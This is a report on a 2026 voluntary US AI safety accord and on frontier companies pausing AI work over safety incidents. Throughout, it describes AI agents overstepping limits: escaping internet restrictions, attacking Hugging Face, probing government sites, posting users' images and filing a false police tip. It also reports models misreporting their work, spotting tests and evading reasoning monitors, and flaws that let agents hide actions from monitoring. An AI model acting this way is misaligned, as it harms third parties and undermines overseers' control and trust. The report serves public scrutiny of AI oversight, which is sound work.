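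But none of the four layers requires a company to stop. It must fix a problem, but it may keep training the model, using it internally or selling it in the meantime. An auditor who concludes that a model is dangerous reports to the company's own board, which decides what to do. In that respect the accord formalizes Kratsios's advice by leaving the decision to stop to the company.

The terms also leave a lot of room for interpretation. The government does not appoint a common auditor, and the signatories did not agree on one way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two companies could both say they had an independent evaluator even if one let evaluators watch a training run with nearly the same access as an employee, as Amodei had proposed, and the other gave them a finished model for a week.

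The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. Trump signed this agreement between competitors two weeks after Sacks had accused them of wanting a cartel. Although Trump had recently called himself the only guardrail AI needs, he and the other signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They did not say when.

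Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood "they have to self-police". He described the accord as "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks it, and it does not specify who decides whether a company has done so, as a constitution usually would. A company that breaks the accord mainly risks embarrassment, unless the FTC can show that the company deceived its customers.

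### Who welcomed the accord and who did not

The executives who signed the accord were all positive about it, some more than others. Pichai called it "historic and consequential", Amodei called it a way "to win safely", and Zuckerberg described it as "a start". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

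Start-up founders were also pleased, but mostly with what the government had left alone. The Los Angeles Times found them in high spirits at San Francisco's Tech Week in early October. At one investment event, founders and investors said the hands-off approach would mean higher profits for companies building AI for defence and security. A speaker from the market research firm PitchBook pointed to $13.5 billion of planned defence spending on AI and autonomous systems. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose head advises Trump on science and technology, organised Tech Week. The founders' welcome shows that the accord would not hold up their businesses, but it is little evidence of whether the four layers would catch a dangerous model.

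Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" and objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Jeannie Paterson, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, warned that self-regulation could produce "only minimal safeguards".

David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and said it left the companies a lot of freedom. He also said that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart and that he expected very serious safety challenges soon. At that pace, a board committee that meets every three months could review a model after its successor was already running. This is a stronger reason to give somebody standing authority to act than to write a long list of technical requirements.

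Sarah Myers West, a former AI adviser to the FTC who now helps run the non-profit AI Now, compared the accord with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made under President Biden. Those included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the new accord lacks. She said self-regulation has "consistently done one thing, which is failed to work". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worried that companies could pressure the evaluators they hire. He also asked whether executives should make decisions with such broad consequences for society.

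The White House replied by repeating Trump's remarks about working with industry to balance innovation and security. It did not directly answer the Associated Press's questions about how it would monitor what the companies did. The reply therefore left open the critics' main question, which was who would check on the companies.

### What has happened since

By mid-October some of the companies had begun preparing, a few of them before the accord. OpenAI said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators and discussing joint work with industry groups. Meta had updated its standards for training, testing and releasing its most capable models, and cited changes in how its board works. Google referred to a post by Pichai about the company's testing and its work with others on common norms. Nvidia and SpaceXAI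 did not respond to the Associated Press.

None of the companies said that an outside auditor had finished an assessment under the accord. Two weeks was too short for that, so the lack of results does not count against them. Contracts with evaluators are still the best early sign, because they cost money and give an outsider some access. A company's statement that it already tests its models properly describes nothing beyond what it was doing before it signed.

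OpenAI also had trouble with a subject central to the third layer when, in the second week of October, it dismissed three safety researchers for what it described as violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence does not settle who was right. Companies need rules on confidential material, but outside evaluators learn a great deal from employees, who will say less if they are unsure what could get them fired.

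The administration soon wanted more than voluntary disclosure. On 9 October Anthropic revealed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House said it expected full transparency from the company. It said notifying the government and fixing the problem was "not optional", and called this "a critical national security obligation". Yet the accord Anthropic signed ten days earlier is voluntary, and its four layers do not include a duty to report incidents to the government.

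Trump also said at the signing that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name the members or explain how it would work. On the same day, he signed an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and gave his science and technology adviser, Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition. A careful definition could matter a great deal because Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and the administration now uses that word for all AI, including simple tools such as spam filters.

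If the 120 days run from Clayton's appointment, his force must make its recommendations by about 1 February 2027, a month after the new Congress takes office.

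## Have companies stopped when they found safety problems?

On 20 September, the day of Kratsios's interview, OpenAI stopped a training run because the model had got past its internet restrictions. Within days, the company also halted other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic held something back over safety at least five times in 2026, each time by the company's own decision.

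| Case | What the company found | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models | General release | About two months, until a similar model came out with safeguards |
| OpenAI, May | An internal model disobeyed a researcher | Use of that model | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, July and August | Agents attacked Hugging Face, and the next model might have critical hacking abilities | Some internal use and part of training | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
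| OpenAI, September | A model got past its internet restrictions | Training, testing and internal use with tools | Up to 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra misled users and exceeded its instructions | Release | For good, though a successor came out in November |

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a large increase in the model's ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

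In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding those flaws was less clear.

The restriction lasted until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If rivals were roughly on trend, Anthropic could wait two months without losing its lead in hacking ability. It kept developing new models in the meantime. The case is therefore good evidence that a leading company will hold back a release, but weak evidence that it would stop training. The government did not accept that the new safeguards were good enough, and forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch.

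### OpenAI's summer pause

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon let them execute code again under tighter restrictions, then decided project by project what else could resume, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

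OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Pausing this stage was sensible because it is largely what makes a model a persistent agent.

OpenAI was also cautious because on 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy. Altman said OpenAI was keeping a commitment to step in when its models' capabilities outpace its ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. He also called for industry-wide safety standards, but OpenAI paused some training without waiting for them.

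OpenAI's pause was partial. Smaller training runs and tests continued, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved projects into its more secure systems.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Meanwhile at least one rival, Meta, was speeding up, to judge by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Yet OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and remained one of the leading companies. It clearly recovered from a two-week partial pause, but a company that stopped for six months might not recover so easily.

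OpenAI had also taken an internal model out of service for two weeks after the incident in May, as Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026) reported. The public did not hear about it until September.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September OpenAI was training a model on a search task using a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. The model found a gap in the restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running an existing model, so the pause covered testing and much internal use as well as training. OpenAI also said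 it would not resume training the model that had bypassed the restrictions.

News reports disagree about when the pause began. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a later OpenAI statement that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That means the pause began on 20 September.

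The 11 days probably began when OpenAI stopped the first run, because it said it decided on the wider pause "subsequently". The wider pause may therefore have been a few days shorter. How much training stopped is also uncertain. OpenAI's September statement covers all training of its most capable models, but its October statement mentions only that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed, so pretraining may have continued.

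OpenAI kept launching products. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the same week.

OpenAI took longer than it should have to stop the first run. In September, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. They did so about two and a half hours later. Under rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If those rules applied to this alert, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

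OpenAI described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company had tightened its security after July. OpenAI paused without an outside order, and the model had done little damage. This is probably the best example of a company doing what Kratsios recommended.

### How OpenAI decided to resume

OpenAI had decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses.

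OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let agents leave their isolated environments, move between systems, communicate with one another and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting runs down. It said the tests had revealed no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

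OpenAI's pause was useful because it exposed many more weaknesses than the one that caused it. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the tests also helped other companies that rely on it. It is harder to say whether the pause was long enough, because OpenAI itself set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

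Helen Toner called taking more time "a good decision" in an NPR interview on 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. Toner is executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member who voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023.

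Toner was less confident that companies would keep making good decisions. She said there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, so companies are improvising, and each weighs the evidence a little differently. They are also racing each other, and she doubted the public could trust a company to judge risks well with "a competitor breathing down their neck". She wanted outside auditors with at least government certification, and legal protection so that the company would not have power over them.

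OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Future safety problems will show whether it still does so when a competitor is closer or the delay would be longer.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It withheld the model because of how the model behaved in tests. OpenAI had paused training for a different reason, a gap in its security, but Toner's interviewer conflated the two decisions.

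OpenAI's new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it used outside tools and services without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Jain described a trade-off to *The Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the decision. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but one that never gives up may get around a restriction it should have respected. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) quotes her as saying the company has to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". Toner made a similar point about agents in general, saying companies deliberately train them to be persistent.

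Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while others call it a cancellation. OpenAI scrapped this version but will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. The cancellation therefore preserved most of the company's investment in the model.

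The decision still came at a bad time for OpenAI. Its annual conference for software developers was the next day, and Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. *The Wall Street Journal* called the decision a rare case of a major AI company dropping a release over safety. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have launched the model and promised to improve it.

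OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued the company in June and was asking a state court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. Uthmeier said that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, "he can join our ask to the court". A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. These pressures didn't oblige OpenAI to withhold the model, but they make it hard to know what the company would have done if courts and lawmakers had left it alone, as Kratsios seemed to prefer.

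### When OpenAI went ahead

Companies don't treat every known safety problem as a reason to stop. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with mixed test results. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduced these omissions.

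OpenAI's safety report, as Zvi quotes it, also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Those findings weaken confidence in the other tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Pachocki had written in September that he expected confidence in monitoring to become the main limit on AI progress. Two months later, OpenAI did not consider losing some of that confidence serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI may have been right, since the model had improved in other ways and the company published the bad results. But it had no fixed rule on how much worse a model could get before the company would hold it back.

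In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week so that the company could launch it on schedule in May. Managers had invited staff to the launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The stakes were lower because GPT-4o was much less capable than the models of 2026. Still, it is hard for testers to recommend a delay when the company has set a launch date before seeing their results.

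### What company policies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, promised to define the level of risk from a model that they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own limits.

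By the following year, some of them had said that their safeguards could depend on what competitors did. Since April 2025, OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has let the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the exception, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

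Meta's written policy of the same month was firmer. In it, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk if the company could not reduce the danger. But a model would reach that level only if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, so Meta would not necessarily have to stop if a rival's model could already do the same thing.

In under two years, companies' promises to pause came to depend much more on what their competitors were doing. Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It now commits to a delay only if it has a clear lead.

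Companies have also changed their safety rules shortly before the rules would have applied to a new model. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that model so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had a good technical reason, but nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

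OpenAI's case in August 2026 mattered more. Its April 2025 policy required it to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level. By 18 August it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not clearly breach the policy, because it had not established that the model was Critical and had imposed its strictest security on work with it. But the policy did not really bind OpenAI, because the company could rewrite it while deciding whether it applied.

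OpenAI promised in September to respond "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", including by slowing or stopping work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The promise covers development as well as release, and OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

By November OpenAI was describing pauses as a normal part of its work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back to allow more time, and describes safety checks during research, before internal use and before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control over a model and who is responsible for managing risks. The framework also includes a process for approving changes to it, which could make a hurried rewrite harder, though OpenAI still approves the changes.

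Some of the people who know these policies best think policymakers should add to them. Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic were among 22 scientists and other experts who called in late September for auditors inside frontier companies and "concrete safety requirements". According to PYMNTS, their paper, published by the University of Cambridge, also found that the share of Anthropic's AI research completed by its own systems with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in the five months to August. A policy that applies mainly before release would miss most of the risk from that work.

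### Have companies kept earlier promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies, including Kratsios's former employer Scale AI, on eight commitments they had made to President Biden's administration, beginning in 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed marking scheme for each commitment and gave companies credit for what they had publicly disclosed.

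OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure openness as much as behaviour. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would get no credit, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. A company can also earn credit for describing a practice that it follows badly. None of the eight commitments was a promise to pause, so the study cannot show whether companies would keep one. It does show that most companies did not give the public enough information to check whether they had kept the promises they made.

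The Future of Life Institute asked experts to grade seven companies more broadly for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, using 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people could no longer control. The grades depend on the experts' judgement, but a low mark in that area is consistent with Hubinger's later admission about Anthropic.

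Even a simple promise about publishing can be hard to enforce. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises on openness it made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for such a report and named no one to settle disagreements, so the dispute was left unresolved.

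### Whether warnings reach the people who can stop work

A company can pause only for problems it knows about, and in September OpenAI was still discovering what its agents had done over the summer. The agents had taken information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere, and had found keys to a data service at the Department of Education. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had also tried to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Both agencies said they had found no harm.

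OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents took images that ChatGPT users had provided and posted them on photo-sharing websites. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Altman admitted that the review had been slower than he wanted, and said the company was searching through petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of records. The delay is understandable given that volume, but it means that OpenAI kept training and releasing models during the summer without knowing about many of the incidents that might have persuaded it to stop.

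Employees who notice a problem must be able to tell somebody. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said it had investigated before acting.

The researchers disputed that account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

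Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher whose job is to inform an evaluator may still share information that company rules protect. Two weeks after the dismissals, METR and Redwood published the weaknesses from their pilot review, which shows how much OpenAI could lose if its staff became afraid to talk to evaluators.

Executives may also hear a warning and disagree with it. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found in internal tests that models far more powerful than their public ones were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report does not establish how many employees held each view, and worried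 employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe. In their replies, neither company committed to stop training.

Kratsios said that companies could stop "if you do believe" their technology is unsafe, but he did not say whose belief counts. Some employees at both companies already believed it was, but their executives made the final decision. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though that would not have prevented the July attack or the September incident.
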